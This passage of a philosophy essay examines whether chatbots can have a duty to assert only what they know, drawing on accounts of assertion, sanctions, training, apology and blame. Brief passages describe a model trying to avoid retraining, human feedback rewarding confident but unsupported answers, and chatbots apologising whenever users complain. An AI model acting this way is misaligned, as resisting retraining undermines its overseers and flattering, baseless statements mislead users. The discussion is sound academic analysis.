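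### Other places to look for the duty

Machines could still have a duty to know even though Humanity fails. Kelp and Simion claim that a rule makes sense where the three conditions hold, but they don't have to claim that it makes sense only there. Kelp himself offers another possible source for the duty, one that doesn't mention aversion to criticism. He holds that a part of a system functions as it ought to if and only if it functions normally. A heart ought to beat at a certain rate because hearts were beating at that rate when they acquired their function. In the exchange of assertions, speakers normally assert what they know, so a speaker asserts as she ought to if and only if she asserts from knowledge.

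The creationist teacher seems to be a counterexample to this account, because her class learns just as much even though she doesn't believe what she teaches. Kelp replies that a norm based on normal functioning can require more than the minimum needed to fulfil the function. A bird might fly equally well with some wing bones missing and the others rearranged, but its wings ought to have the structure that wings had when they acquired their function. Similarly, assertions came to give people knowledge in a practice where speakers mostly believed what they said, so the norm still requires belief.

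Kelp calls this a prescriptive norm, and it would be easier to extend to machines than the derivation from Humanity. Simion and Kelp have applied reasoning from functions to the obligations of AI systems. But the heart example shows how weak this "ought" is. A heart that beats too slowly hasn't disobeyed anyone and needs no excuse, so by the tests that separate duties from grades, its norm is a standard for working well. The barista's "ought" is stronger because he can understand the procedure and choose to ignore it. If a speaker's "ought" is also stronger than a heart's, something other than normal functioning must make it so.

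Graham looks for the source of this duty in social norms. He starts from the claim that the interests of speakers and hearers often conflict. Sometimes they align, as when someone who wants a lift from the airport has good reason to give the right arrival time. But people also gain by deceiving one another, and too much deception would make hearers stop listening. Hearers protect themselves partly by checking what they hear and remembering who has misled them, so a speaker who wants to be believed in the future has a reason to tell the truth.

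Graham thinks people also enforce a norm of telling the truth. He says a social norm requires that enough people in a group accept a rule and know that others accept it too. They demand compliance, disapprove of violations and admit fault when someone rightly criticizes them. His example is holding a door open for strangers, which Americans expect of one another but, he reports, South Koreans don't. Such norms can change people's incentives, so someone who would otherwise gain by lying may tell the truth to avoid guilt or other people's disapproval.

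This explains how a duty could be more than a useful idea. It also confirms how much the human duty depends on human psychology, because guilt, shame and the wish for esteem play the role that aversion to criticism plays for Kelp and Simion. This second derivation would therefore also be incomplete for a chatbot that had none of the three. Graham's norm concerns truth rather than knowledge, so a defender of the knowledge rule would still have to show that people punish lucky guesses as well as falsehoods.

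### Too many functions and too many rules

Ichikawa finds much of Kelp and Simion's account plausible but doubts that it singles out the knowledge rule. One problem is that assertion may have many functions, since the three conditions allow a thing to have any number of them. Ichikawa lists effects that seem to qualify, including giving hearers true beliefs, expressing what speakers believe, building social ties, settling questions and motivating people to act together. All of these benefited our ancestors and help explain why people still make assertions. If so, assertion can have the function of producing true beliefs as well as knowledge, and Kelp and Simion have no reason to disagree with philosophers such as Graham.

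This is a problem for the grade, because Kelp and Simion define a good token of a kind as one with a disposition to fulfil "its" function, and they acknowledge elsewhere that a thing can have more than one. A cup of espresso that the customer spills right after paying has fulfilled its economic function but not its culinary one. Ichikawa asks whether that is a good cup of espresso, since the definition seems to imply both that it is and that it isn't. In a footnote, Kelp and Simion say they simply assume that assertion has only one function to do with knowledge and belief. Greco adds that speakers have purposes of their own, such as giving a hearer a reason to believe something, and that fulfilling these purposes plausibly makes an assertion better too.

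We can answer this objection by making the grade relative to a function. An assertion can then be good for giving knowledge and bad for building friendships. But we need a reason to care about one function more than another. In Ines's case the reason is clear, because she asked in order to find out when the deadline was. If someone uses a chatbot to write a bedtime story, we would need to grade its output by a different function.

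The second problem, which concerns the duty, is that if the knowledge rule makes sense because it helps assertions give hearers knowledge, then so do many other rules. Hearers can't be given knowledge they already have, so Ichikawa proposes a "News" rule that speakers should assert only what their audience doesn't already know. Hearers also can't gain knowledge from an assertion they don't believe, so he proposes a "Credulity" rule that speakers should assert something only if their audience will come to believe it as a result. Breaking the knowledge rule usually stops an assertion from giving knowledge, but breaking either of these always does. People sometimes complain "That's old news" or "I don't believe you", so the rules aren't wholly fanciful.

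He then suggests a rule that speakers may assert something only if their audience will thereby come to know it. This rule matches the function perfectly. One objection is that the rule may seem unfair, because speakers can't always tell what a hearer will come to know. A defender of the knowledge rule can't rely much on this objection, since speakers can't always tell whether they themselves know something either.

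### What the rules do to the success rate

How much a rule helps depends on how we measure reliability. Ichikawa distinguishes two ratios. Ratio A is the share of all assertions that give hearers knowledge, and it measures how reliably assertion fulfils the function that Kelp and Simion assign to it. Ratio B is the share of belief-producing assertions that give hearers knowledge, and it measures how safe it is to believe what one hears.

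Suppose, with invented numbers, that people make 1,000 assertions. The speakers know 600 of them to be true, and 540 of these give the hearer knowledge. Of the 400 that the speakers don't know to be true, only 10 give the hearer knowledge, in cases like that of the creationist teacher. So 550 of the 1,000 assertions succeed, and Ratio A is 55%. If the speakers obey the knowledge rule, they make only the 600 assertions they know to be true. Of these, 540 succeed, so Ratio A rises to 90%.

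To compare the other rules, suppose that of the 60 known assertions that failed, 40 told hearers what they already knew and 20 told them things they didn't believe. Suppose too that all 400 assertions made without knowledge gave hearers new beliefs. Then 940 assertions produced new beliefs.

| What people do | Ratio A | Ratio B |
|---|---|---|
| Speakers follow no rule | 550 of 1,000 (55%) | 550 of 940 (59%) |
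| Speakers obey the knowledge rule | 540 of 600 (90%) | 540 of 540 (100%) |
| Speakers obey only the News rule | 550 of 960 (57%) | 550 of 940 (59%) |
| Speakers obey both rules | 540 of 560 (96%) | 540 of 540 (100%) |
| Speakers follow no rule, but challenges stop hearers from believing 300 assertions made without knowledge | 550 of 1,000 (55%) | 550 of 640 (86%) |

The last row illustrates Ichikawa's objection to Kelp and Simion's second reason for the knowledge rule. When a bystander says "You don't know that!" and a hearer therefore doesn't believe the speaker, the hearer avoids a belief that wouldn't have been knowledge. This raises Ratio B. But the speaker has still made an assertion that gave no one knowledge, so Ratio A doesn't change. Kelp and Simion need Ratio A to rise, because the function they describe belongs to assertions.

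They could reply that a challenge also affects what the speaker does next. If the clerk dislikes criticism, he will check the next deadline or admit that he doesn't know it, and Ratio A will rise after all. This seems right, but the challenge then improves assertion only through the speaker's aversion to criticism, which the Humanity condition was meant to cover. If a friend had told Ines that the chatbot couldn't know the deadline, she would have been safer, but the chatbot would have given the next student the same answer unless somebody had changed the system.

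The other rows give Kelp and Simion some support. Ichikawa points out that every assertion that breaks the News rule is bound to fail, but a rule with this property may still prevent few failures. In the invented case, ignorance causes 390 of the 450 failures and old news only 40, so the knowledge rule helps far more. The order would change with other numbers, and in a village where everyone repeats the same well-known gossip, the News rule might help most. The functional argument therefore can't rank the rules without facts about why assertions fail, and it supports any rule that prevents some of the failures.

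Ichikawa is also cautious about the first reason, that hearers rarely learn from speakers who don't know, though he accepts that it has some force. Enforcing the knowledge rule might have side effects, such as frightening people who do know things into silence. If 100 of the 600 knowledgeable assertions went unmade for this reason, and the same proportion of the rest succeeded, Ratio A would still be 90%, because it is calculated only from assertions people make. But hearers would gain only 450 pieces of knowledge instead of 540.

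Ichikawa also considers rules that require people to speak. These could raise Ratio A by adding assertions that mostly succeed, whereas the other rules raise it by preventing assertions that would fail. One such rule requires a speaker to assert whatever she knows and her audience doesn't. If this rule added 500 assertions to the original 1,000 and 450 of the new ones succeeded, there would be 1,000 successes in 1,500 assertions, and Ratio A would rise from 55% to 67%. But nobody thinks that people have a duty to tell everyone they meet where their dog is and what they had for breakfast, so a rule can improve the practice without anyone having a duty to follow it.

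Many rules would help assertion serve its function, so it is hard to derive a duty from function alone. Something else has to single out the knowledge rule, and the most promising candidate is how people treat one another. They blame a clerk for making up a deadline, but not for leaving out unrelated facts.

### From honesty to knowledge

Frank Hindriks tried to derive the duty in a different way, from honesty. Ball sets out his argument, which runs roughly as follows:

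1. To assert something is, at least in part, to express a belief in it.
2. In situations of normal trust, a speaker must express a belief only if she has it.
3. So, in situations of normal trust, a speaker must assert only what she believes.
4. A person must believe only what she knows.
5. So, in situations of normal trust, a speaker must assert only what she knows.

"Expressing" a belief is used here in a technical sense from Kent Bach and Robert Harnish. A speaker expresses a belief if she intends her hearer to take her words as a reason to think that she has it, and intends the hearer to recognise this intention. Liars therefore express beliefs they don't hold. Bach reaches a similar conclusion to Hindriks. He thinks assertion needs only a rule about belief, and that the knowledge rule results from combining this with a separate norm that beliefs should be knowledge.

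Ball objects that "must" changes its meaning during the argument. In step 2 it expresses a moral duty to be sincere, but in step 4 it expresses a norm about how a person should manage her own beliefs, which isn't moral because it doesn't concern how she treats anyone else. The conclusion is meant to be moral, so it doesn't follow. For example, a clerk might believe on a hunch that the deadline is 15 March and tell a student so. He is being honest, so he keeps the moral duty in step 2 and breaks only the norm in step 4.

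Anyone who asserts something without knowing it breaks one norm or the other, because either she doesn't believe it, and is insincere, or she believes it without knowing it. Ball anticipates a reply along these lines, that she must therefore have some kind of obligation to assert only what she knows. He answers that the argument doesn't identify any recognisable kind of obligation to this effect. The clerk's case supports him. The clerk is wrong to believe on a hunch, and this would be just as wrong if he had said nothing to the student. The argument hasn't shown that anything further is wrong with his speaking.

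Ball suggests two ways to repair the argument. One is to say that assertion expresses knowledge. A sincere speaker would then need to have the knowledge she expresses, and step 4 would be unnecessary. This works only if knowledge is a state of mind, as belief is, and philosophers disagree about that.

The other repair relies on the norms for the hearer's beliefs. Suppose that a speaker who asserts something expresses an intention that her hearer believe it. If she is sincere, she has this intention. The hearer must believe only what he knows, and he can learn something by being told it only if the speaker knows it. Suppose also that people have a moral duty not to undermine others' efforts to meet the norms on their beliefs. It follows that a speaker must not intend a hearer to believe something she doesn't know herself, and so she must not assert it.

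This version is more convincing because it explains what is wrong with the clerk's speaking: the student relies on him, and he is leading her into a belief that won't be knowledge. Ball thinks people can morally criticize a speaker who hasn't done enough to make sure she is right when a hearer depends on her about something important. But the repaired argument has two weak points. The creationist teacher seems to show that hearers can sometimes learn from a speaker who doesn't know. Ball also admits that the force of the norm on belief is unclear. It might place a demand on each believer, or only mean that beliefs ought to be knowledge in the way that chimes ought to strike on the hour. If it only means the second, the hearer has no obligation for the speaker to undermine.

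Both repairs also keep Hindriks's restriction to situations of normal trust. He included it because of the case in which a murderer comes to someone's door and asks whether their friend, whom the murderer wants to kill, is inside. Kant held that one must not lie even then. Hindriks sides with Bernard Williams, who thought this preposterous, and concludes that no duty to know applies in such a situation. Ball agrees that one should lie to the murderer but thinks something still counts against lying. He therefore prefers a rule that covers every assertion but that more important considerations can outweigh. He doesn't derive such a rule.

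In *FFAA and KRA*, the chapter of their book that contains the derivation from Humanity, Kelp and Simion (2021) also find Bach's and Hindriks's approach unsatisfactory. The approach would also be hard to extend to chatbots, because Hindriks's first step requires a speaker with intentions about what her hearer will think, and his second requires one who can be sincere. A system with no intentions expresses no beliefs in Bach and Harnish's sense, so the duty of sincerity wouldn't apply to its outputs.

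## Can a chatbot be bound by a duty to know, or blamed for breaking it?

A chatbot may not mind criticism, but developers change its answers by training it on people's judgements. If that training is a kind of penalty, a chatbot might have the same duty to know as the clerk who guesses at a deadline.

### Sanctions and interests

Philosophers disagree about what makes a speaker subject to the norm of assertion. Perhaps she has to understand the norm, or commit herself to it. Patrick Butlin and Emanuel Viebahn propose in *AI assertion* that the agents she deals with have to be able to sanction her for breaking it.

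The sanction they have in mind is a loss of credibility. Iwan Williams and Tim Bayne, who examine the proposal in *Chatting with Bots*, break it down into three conditions:

- Others keep track of how credible the speaker is.
- The speaker is sensitive to the fact that they do.
- Losing credibility is bad for the speaker.

The clerk meets all three conditions. If he keeps giving out wrong deadlines, students stop trusting him, he notices, and he may lose his job. A chatbot meets the tracking condition, because Ines and her friends can learn that the university's chatbot is bad at dates. Butlin and Viebahn allow that some chatbots may also be sensitive to losing credibility, since developers fine-tune models on people's assessments of their answers, but they deny that this loss is bad for any current chatbot.

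They explain why this matters using the example of a thermometer with a feedback button. People press the button when a reading is wrong, and after enough presses the thermometer cleans and recalibrates itself. Its users keep track of its accuracy, and it responds to what they find. Even so, it seems wrong to say that the thermometer makes assertions or that pressing the button punishes it, because the thermometer loses nothing by giving an inaccurate reading.

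Butlin and Viebahn suggest that to have interests, a system would probably have to be conscious, or at least care about some properties of itself or its surroundings, though they don't give a theory of interests. They see little reason to think that current chatbots meet either condition.

Having interests differs from being averse to criticism, the feature Kelp and Simion rely on. The shameless clerk who enjoys annoying students isn't averse to criticism, but losing credibility is still bad for him if the university dismisses him for it. Conversely, a model could be trained to avoid answers that people criticize, even if nothing is good or bad for it. It would then have something like an aversion to criticism but no interests. So a chatbot could come close to satisfying Kelp and Simion's condition and still fail Butlin and Viebahn's.

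The idea of a penalty supports the condition about interests better than the thermometer case does. A thermometer also can't explain a reading or take one back, among other things, so its lack of interests may not be what matters. A penalty has to make its target worse off, as a fine does by taking money, so losing trust penalizes only someone who is worse off without it. This is a good reason to think that nobody can penalize a system without interests.

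It is less clear that a speaker must be open to sanctions to have a duty. A dying man who tells his family where his will is may be beyond any sanction, but he still ought not to make up the location. Butlin and Viebahn could answer that he belongs to a practice whose members are generally open to sanctions, and that he can still understand what his family expects of him. Kelp and Simion can deal with the shameless clerk in the same way, but in neither case does the reply help show that chatbots can have a duty.

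Someone else's reputation may also be at stake. The forum post *LLM-generated text is not testimony* holds that anyone who publicly asserts something should stake some reputation on it. The university has a reputation to lose when its chatbot invents a date. But the penalty then falls on the university, which is a reason to ask about its duties rather than the chatbot's.

### Is training a punishment?

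Fine-tuning a model on people's ratings of its answers resembles punishment in some ways. It responds to a fault, the people doing the fine-tuning want to discourage that fault, and the fault is usually rarer afterwards.

However, a carpenter who planes a sticking door also responds to a fault and makes it rarer, and nobody thinks she has punished the door. Training differs from ordinary penalties partly in timing. The clerk checks the handbook because he expects a complaint if he gets the date wrong. Training changes the model that will answer next time, but the model that answered Ines may not have anticipated any consequences.

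But foresight can't be the whole difference. People often improve after criticism by habit, without working out what will happen if they slip again. The criticism is still a penalty because it is unpleasant or harmful to them when it comes. So whether training punishes a model depends on whether training is bad for the model. The machine learning term "reward" doesn't help settle this, because it refers to a number that training increases, whether or not anything benefits from the increase.

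The case would change if a model foresaw retraining and tried to avoid it because it wanted to stay as it was. That would be some evidence that it cared about its own properties, which Butlin and Viebahn think might be one requirement for having interests.

Training also differs from ordinary criticism in who does it. On Butlin and Viebahn's account, the sanctions must come from agents the speaker interacts with. Developers usually pay people to rate answers before releasing a model, and Ines isn't one of those raters. A company could add a button for reporting wrong answers and use the reports in later training, but Ines would then be in much the same position as the thermometer's users.

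Human feedback may also reward the wrong thing. *The Polite Liar* argues that it encourages models to be courteous to users while leaving them indifferent to whether their statements are true. Suppose a rater sees two answers to Ines's question, "The deadline for the travel grant is 15 March" and "I can't find that date, so please ask the grants office". A rater who can't check the date may prefer the first because it is more helpful if true. If enough raters do this, the training will encourage the kind of statement that the knowledge norm forbids.

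Some training has this fault, but developers can avoid it by asking raters to compare each answer with the documents behind it. The fault still shows that the rule guides the raters rather than the model. "Mark down any date that the documents don't support" is an instruction to the raters, who can understand it and follow or ignore it. If they do their job well, the model ends up conforming to the rule.

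Training can therefore replace aversion to criticism as a way of improving statements. It may work better, because retraining a model changes every copy that the developer updates, whereas telling off one clerk doesn't change the others. But aversion to criticism also leads people such as Kelp and Simion's baristas to follow a rule themselves. Training doesn't replace that, and in this respect it is like mending the clock chimes.

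### Toddlers and proto-assertion

Williams and Bayne accept that the objections to chatbot assertion are serious, but they think it would be a mistake to dismiss the idea outright. Chatbots switch between apparent statements, questions, warnings and fiction, and people judge a false sentence differently when it belongs to a story they asked for. Chatbots can also defend a statement when a user challenges it, give reasons for it, mostly avoid contradicting it in the next line, and withdraw it when the user shows it to be wrong. We normally expect speakers to do these things, which an instrument such as a thermometer cannot do.

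To make sense of such an in-between case, they consider small children. A toddler who is asked what she did today might answer "Zoo!" Her father works out that she went to the zoo, but it is hard to say whether she has asserted it. She may only half understand the word. She has little idea of what her father already knows, and she doesn't worry about her reputation for accuracy. Yet she can learn from correction, such as being told that the animal in a picture is a rhinoceros and not a dinosaur.

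On their view, there doesn't have to be a moment when a child becomes able to assert. Just as a child who takes a few unsteady steps is on the way to walking, a child who says "Zoo!" is on the way to asserting. They call her utterance a proto-assertion, which has some of the features of assertion, or has them only to a limited degree. They count chatbots as proto-asserters too, with a different mixture of features.

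Williams and Bayne argue that chatbots may partly understand many words, much as a blind person can partly understand "red" from how people use it. On beliefs, they cite a 2024 study of two LLaMA models, in which Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found patterns of internal activity that tracked whether a statement was true. Changing these patterns made the models treat false statements as true and vice versa. Williams and Bayne infer that chatbots probably have states somewhat like beliefs. Evidence that models can reason about other minds was weaker when they wrote, but very young children may also lack that ability.

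The table compares four cases on the features that matter for sanctions and for explaining oneself. The entries for the chatbot and the thermometer under "Losing credibility is bad for it" follow Butlin and Viebahn.

| Case | Others track its credibility | It responds to correction | Losing credibility is bad for it | It can defend and explain its statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
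| Toddler | Loosely | Partly | Doubtful | Hardly |
| Chatbot | Yes | Perhaps, through training | No | To a large extent |
| Thermometer with a feedback button | Yes | Yes | No | No |

The last column gives Williams and Bayne's reply to the thermometer example. If proto-assertion required only some of the conditions on sanctions, the thermometer would qualify, and the idea would be trivial. They answer that assertion has many other typical features, which the thermometer lacks. They think that if an engineer added those features one by one, we would become less sure that the thermometer wasn't a proto-asserter.

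Mitchell Green and Jan Michel reject the idea of partial speech acts. They say it is unclear what it would mean to perform one to some degree, since promising and asserting are all-or-nothing. Their argument is more convincing for promising than for asserting. A half-understood promise that doesn't bind the person who makes it seems to have failed as a promise, but the toddler who says "Zoo!" does tell her father where she has been.

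The same contrast makes it hard to see how a duty could partly bind a chatbot. Duties that seem partial can be explained in other ways. A ten-year-old who invents an answer deserves less blame than an adult would, but the duty she breaks still binds her completely. Her duties may also be narrower. She may have a duty to know whether she locked the door but not when a grant closes, and that narrower duty binds her completely too. A duty could also have a vague boundary, so that for some children there is no fact about whether they have it yet, but this wouldn't mean that they have part of it.

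We don't need to decide whether the toddler is already bound by the duty to know. Her father corrects her as if she were, because this helps her become a speaker who is. Correcting a chatbot may improve its answers, but we have no similar reason to expect that it will come to be bound by the duty.

Chatbots do well at explaining statements, switching between fact and fiction, and using words sensibly. Improving at these makes a system more like an asserter, but it brings the system no closer to having a duty if that depends on having something at stake. The toddler can hardly explain anything, but she has interests, and some of them depend on being believed. Williams and Bayne say that there is no robust sense in which losing credibility is bad for young children, but a child whose parents don't believe her about an earache is clearly worse off.

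### Models can represent a norm without its binding them

Some philosophers think that a norm binds only speakers who understand it. Williams and Bayne suggest that chatbots may understand the norms of assertion implicitly, because their behaviour mostly fits those norms. In *Assertion and Belief*, Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested a similar idea using versions of Moore's absurd sentence, such as "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that."

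They gave 12 language models (Claude Haiku 5.5 and 11 with openly available weights) sentences built from 200 statements and asked whether a speaker called Robin made sense in saying them. Overall, the models, like people, rated Moore's sentences as less sensible than harmless ones ("but that's okay") and more sensible than contradictions ("but it isn't").

The researchers then changed the story so that Robin was reading the first half aloud from a worksheet and adding a comment of her own. She was no longer asserting that the gate was closed, so the oddness should have disappeared. The models' acceptance of Moore's sentence rose by an average of 53 percentage points when they reasoned step by step before answering, and by 40 when they didn't. For the harmless sentences, it rose by only 6 points with step-by-step reasoning and 15 without. The models were therefore responding to what Robin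 was doing with the words as well as to the words themselves.

Zheng and colleagues tested which norm the models attributed to speakers by having them rate how likely a speaker named Robin was to say each of four sentences in 12 situations. The situations differed in what was true, what evidence Robin had, what she believed, and whether she was asserting anything. In one, a glass skywalk is safe and Robin has engineering evidence that it is, but she believes that it isn't. A justification norm would let her say that the skywalk is safe, while a belief norm would let her say that it isn't.

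Nearly all the models expected her to say it wasn't safe. Across all situations, three of the four model families fitted the belief norm better than the justification norm. The fourth, K2, fitted both equally well when it reasoned step by step.

The study didn't test a knowledge norm, but such a norm would differ in the skywalk case by forbidding both statements. Robin doesn't know that the skywalk is safe, because she doesn't believe it, and she can't know that it is unsafe, because it isn't. The models rated her as likely to say that it is unsafe, which the knowledge norm forbids. These ratings don't show that the models would rate the statement as permissible, because someone who accepts the knowledge norm could still predict that Robin will say what she believes.

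The models were also inconsistent about what Robin would say. Most of them had treated Moore's sentence as something she wouldn't say in certain situations, but when the researchers gave them the sentence and asked which situations she might be in, they included some of those same situations. With step-by-step reasoning, they included 27% to 58% of the situations they had ruled out, depending on the model family. The Qwen models and Haiku mentioned Moore by name in their written reasoning more than 89% of the time. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models have learned the paradox as a fact about sentences, not as a requirement on speakers.

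A model that passed all these tests might still not be subject to the norm. An anthropologist can describe the rules of a society she doesn't belong to, and a chess book contains the rules of chess but can't break them. The models answered questions about Robin's statements, not their own, so a model could judge Robin perfectly and still invent a deadline for Ines.

A model's representations matter in a more limited way. If duties apply only to those able to follow them, a system with no grasp of the norm couldn't have the duty. These results suggest that models have at least some of the information they would need to follow it.

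### Changing the theory of assertion

Perhaps theories of assertion demand too much because philosophers designed them for people. In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) use the example of Lucie, whose bank refuses her a mortgage after an AI system gives her a credit score of 550. It is natural to say that the system says her credit is poor, although it is a network of calculations and nothing like a human conversation produced the score. Cappelen and Dever call existing theories of assertion parochial, and predict that theorists will find a notion of asserting or saying that fits machines if they set aside the features that merely happen to belong to human communication.

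Williams and Bayne doubt that this will work. They point out that someone would have to develop the more abstract theory and show that it is better than the existing ones, and that Cappelen and Dever do neither. In later work (2025), Cappelen and Dever argue that philosophers of language need to rethink the subject completely so that human-like language use is no longer at its centre. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) asks whether the insights of existing theories could survive such a change. It also argues that chatbots' sentences have meanings and can be true or false.

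Whether an AI's outputs count as assertions doesn't matter much for the question of duty. If we define a kind of assertion that covers Lucie's credit score, we can say that the score was an assertion and that it was wrong. But if the definition leaves out guilt, reputation and the wish to avoid criticism, it also leaves out what the arguments for a duty rely on. We would still need to show that this new kind of assertion comes with a duty. Grading the output is easier, because that only requires it to mean something that could be true or false.

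Mahrad Almotahari takes the opposite approach in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*. He starts from Paul Grice's view that conversation is a cooperative activity. A cooperative speaker considers what the other person wants from the conversation and speaks accordingly. Almotahari calls this disposition discursive respect.

He argues that people who receive this kind of respect in a shared activity have to return it. If you ask a lost stranger at a railway station whether she needs help, and then walk off as soon as she starts to explain, you treat her badly, because your offer started something you both had to keep up. If she does her part and you don't, you are mooching off her.

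Suppose Ines closes the browser tab while the chatbot is halfway through a reply. She doesn't owe it an explanation or an apology. Almotahari infers that the chatbot has nothing like discursive respect for her, because if it did, she would owe it respect in return. He argues that it therefore can't be a cooperative speaker. Because assertion at its best passes on knowledge through cooperation, he concludes that current chatbots can't assert.

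If he is right, chatbots also have no duty to know. One of Grice's maxims, in Almotahari's wording, is "Speak knowledgeably!", which partners in a conversation can demand of each other. Ines can't demand this of a chatbot if it isn't her partner.

Almotahari considers the objection that a sufficiently accurate chatbot could give people knowledge whether or not it respected them. He agrees that it could, but compares this to how macaques inform one another through reliable signals. He also compares some people's feeling that they ought to be polite to chatbots to the discomfort of players who have to hurt a virtual dog in a video game, although they know it isn't real.

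The argument is weakest where it moves from what we owe a chatbot to what the chatbot itself is like. Almotahari suggests that we owe discursive respect to creatures that a lack of it can harm, for example by making them feel small. But he defines that respect as a disposition to take the other person's goal into account and act on it. A system might have that disposition and be impossible to harm. Ines would then owe it no discursive respect, even though it respected her in his sense.

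He could reply that nothing invulnerable can really respect anyone, but he would then be adding vulnerability to the definition. His argument would rest on the same claim as Butlin and Viebahn's, that nothing is at stake for a chatbot. The two arguments would then be less independent than they look, and evidence that an AI system has interests would weaken both.

### Could a chatbot deserve blame?

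When we blame someone for breaking a duty, we usually expect an answer, such as an explanation, an excuse or an apology. *Designing Accountable Systems* (2021) reports a definition of accountability by the political scientist Staffan Lindberg that makes the demand for an explanation precise. An agent is accountable for some area if another party has the right to make the agent explain its decisions there, and to sanction the agent if it doesn't. The paper adds that the agent must know that it has to give an account.

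Lindberg separates the penalty for refusing to explain a decision from any penalty for the decision itself. The clerk's manager might forgive him for getting a deadline wrong but discipline him for refusing to say where he got it.

Ines can ask the chatbot why it said 15 March, and it will probably produce an explanation, but that explanation is more generated text and may not describe what produced the date. Zheng and colleagues similarly point out that the reasoning models write out before they answer need not match the computation behind the answer. People also sometimes invent reasons for what they did. But the clerk's manager can hold him to his explanation and treat a false one as a further offence, whereas a false explanation from the chatbot would be a second defective output.

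Apologies raise the problem more sharply, because chatbots produce so many of them. *Chatbot apologies* (Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz, 2025) records an exchange in which a user told Microsoft Copilot that one of its answers had cost him $130. Copilot said it was really sorry and understood how frustrating this was. But the user hadn't said what the question was, so nothing in the conversation could show that the answer had been wrong.

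Magnus and colleagues compare chatbots' apologies with Nick Smith's account of the weightiest kind of apology, which has twelve typical features. For example, the person apologizing gets the facts right, accepts responsibility, is in fact responsible, feels sorrow or guilt, and commits to doing better. A bank's recording that apologizes for a delay has hardly any of these features. Magnus and colleagues argue that a chatbot's apology, though longer, does no better. Smith treats his list as an ideal, so falling short of it doesn't prove that something isn't an apology. Magnus and colleagues offer two further arguments.

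A speaker apologizes by speaking, as an umpire makes a call, and to do so she must think of the wrong as her own. Chatbots use the word "I" because their training text is full of it. Magnus and colleagues doubt that this gives chatbots any beliefs about themselves, even if they have beliefs about other things.

The other concerns what an apology is for. Someone who accepts an apology assumes that the person apologizing is accountable for what happened and can credibly commit to not doing it again. They say chatbots have no beliefs or intentions, can't make plans or keep up long relationships, and often lose all record of a conversation when the user closes it. Chatbots also tend to apologize whenever a user complains, whether or not the complaint is justified. If Ines had objected to a correct deadline, she might well have received the same apology.

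These reasons aren't equally strong. The one about memory depends on how companies build their products, and Magnus and colleagues note that better versions already carry information from one conversation to the next. Whether models have beliefs is disputed. The point about commitment is harder to answer. Students can hold the clerk to his promise to check in future, but after the chatbot generates the same promise, the next student may get the same wrong date unless someone at the university adds the right document. Magnus and colleagues say that even if the chatbot does improve, this doesn't show that the apology expressed a decision to change.

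### Criticism and correction without blame

We can criticize a chatbot's answer and try to correct it. Almotahari observes that people manage uncooperative very young children instead of blaming them, and managing a chatbot raises no special puzzle. We can criticize an error as severely as it deserves without resenting the chatbot or expecting remorse from it.

Magnus and colleagues describe more useful ways for a chatbot to respond to errors. It could signal credibly that it will avoid similar mistakes, and express more regret for serious errors than for trivial ones. It could also decline to apologize when its answer was right, and warn users not to rely on it where it is unreliable. These changes wouldn't make it an agent that takes responsibility, but users could learn from its words how far to trust it, which they can't do from its present apologies.

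Withdrawing a false statement is another useful response. *Honest but Wrong* (2026) shows formally that a rule of honesty can fail to require this, because the rule compares each statement with what the speaker believed when she made it. She may then leave an honest mistake standing after she learns the truth, so the paper adds a duty to retract any assertion one no longer believes.

The paper states its rule for agents with beliefs, but we can adapt it into a standard for chatbots. If Ines pastes in the official page, which gives 1 March, a good system withdraws its answer of 15 March and doesn't repeat it later in the conversation. A system that keeps defending 15 March has a second defect, which we would miss if we graded only its first answer.

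Correction doesn't do everything that blame does, however. When we blame the clerk, we are partly telling him that he owes the student something, such as an acknowledgement or help with an appeal. Fixing the chatbot helps the next student who asks about the grant, but not Ines, who has already lost hers. If anyone owes her something, it must be one of the people or organisations involved.

### How people judge machines that speak

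Ordinary people seem more willing than philosophers to blame machines. In *Can a Robot Lie?* (2021), Markus Kneer compared people's judgements of a human and a robot that each set out to deceive someone. Participants were willing to say that the robot intended to deceive and had lied, and they blamed it about as much as they blamed the human.

In *Guilty Artificial Minds* (2021), Michael Stuart and Kneer gave 513 participants a story about an agent that knowingly risked causing serious harm. The agent was a person, a group or an AI-driven robot, and the harm either happened or didn't. Participants gave fairly similar ratings of blame and wrongness to all three. They also said that the robot knew of the risk, and when they could say instead that it "knew" only in a metaphorical sense, they generally didn't. Oddly, they blamed the robot less when harm occurred than when it didn't. Stuart and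 Kneer suggest that people may sense that blaming the robot could let the responsible humans off.

These experiments don't show that people hold machines to the knowledge norm. A liar says what he believes to be false, and a reckless agent knows about the risk, but the chatbot that answered Ines may have had no view about the deadline. Participants also read what the robot was trying to do or what it knew. In a closer test, a clerk and a chatbot would each give the same unsupported date, which happens to be right, and participants would judge the answer and the speaker separately.

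People may also respond well to apologies from machines. Magnus and colleagues cite a 2010 study by Min Kyung Lee and others, in which a robot's apology led people to judge it more competent and likeable and to feel closer to it. People who cared mainly about getting the service responded better to compensation. So an apology can restore trust even when nothing justifies that trust, which is a reason to be careful about building chatbots that apologize fluently.

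People can't put a chatbot under a duty just by treating it as if it had one. Someone who swears at a vending machine for keeping her money doesn't give the machine a duty to return it. García-Carpintero's account might seem to imply otherwise, since it bases rules on how people are disposed to treat one another. But a rummy player who lays down too many cards is bound partly because she shares the other players' expectations. If only the users of a chatbot are disposed to blame, those shared expectations are missing.

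## Do a machine's functions give it duties or only standards of good working?

A chatbot might have a duty because of what it is for, even though people can't give it one by blaming it. A cancer-screening program, for example, ought to find tumours regardless of how its users feel about it. Simion and Kelp (2023), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence*, argue that AI systems have obligations because they have functions, and that a system is trustworthy to the extent that it is disposed to meet those obligations.

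### Obligations without a mind

Companies and governments have published many lists of properties that make AI trustworthy, such as safety, fairness and explainability. Simion and Kelp complain that the lists come with no explanation of why a property belongs on them, or of how trustworthiness differs from mere reliability. Philosophers have often explained that difference by looking at the mind of the trusted person. Annette Baier, for example, thought a trustworthy person acts out of goodwill. But people can sensibly ask whether a self-driving car is trustworthy without knowing whether it has goodwill.

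Katherine Hawley's account is less demanding. She holds that trustworthy people avoid commitments they won't fulfil, whatever their motives. We could extend this to machines by saying that a machine's design commits it to working in a certain way. Simion and Kelp object that designs can be bad. A cancer-screening program might be designed so badly that it can't recognise even the most common tumours. It would do everything its design requires, but it would still be supposed to recognise those tumours.

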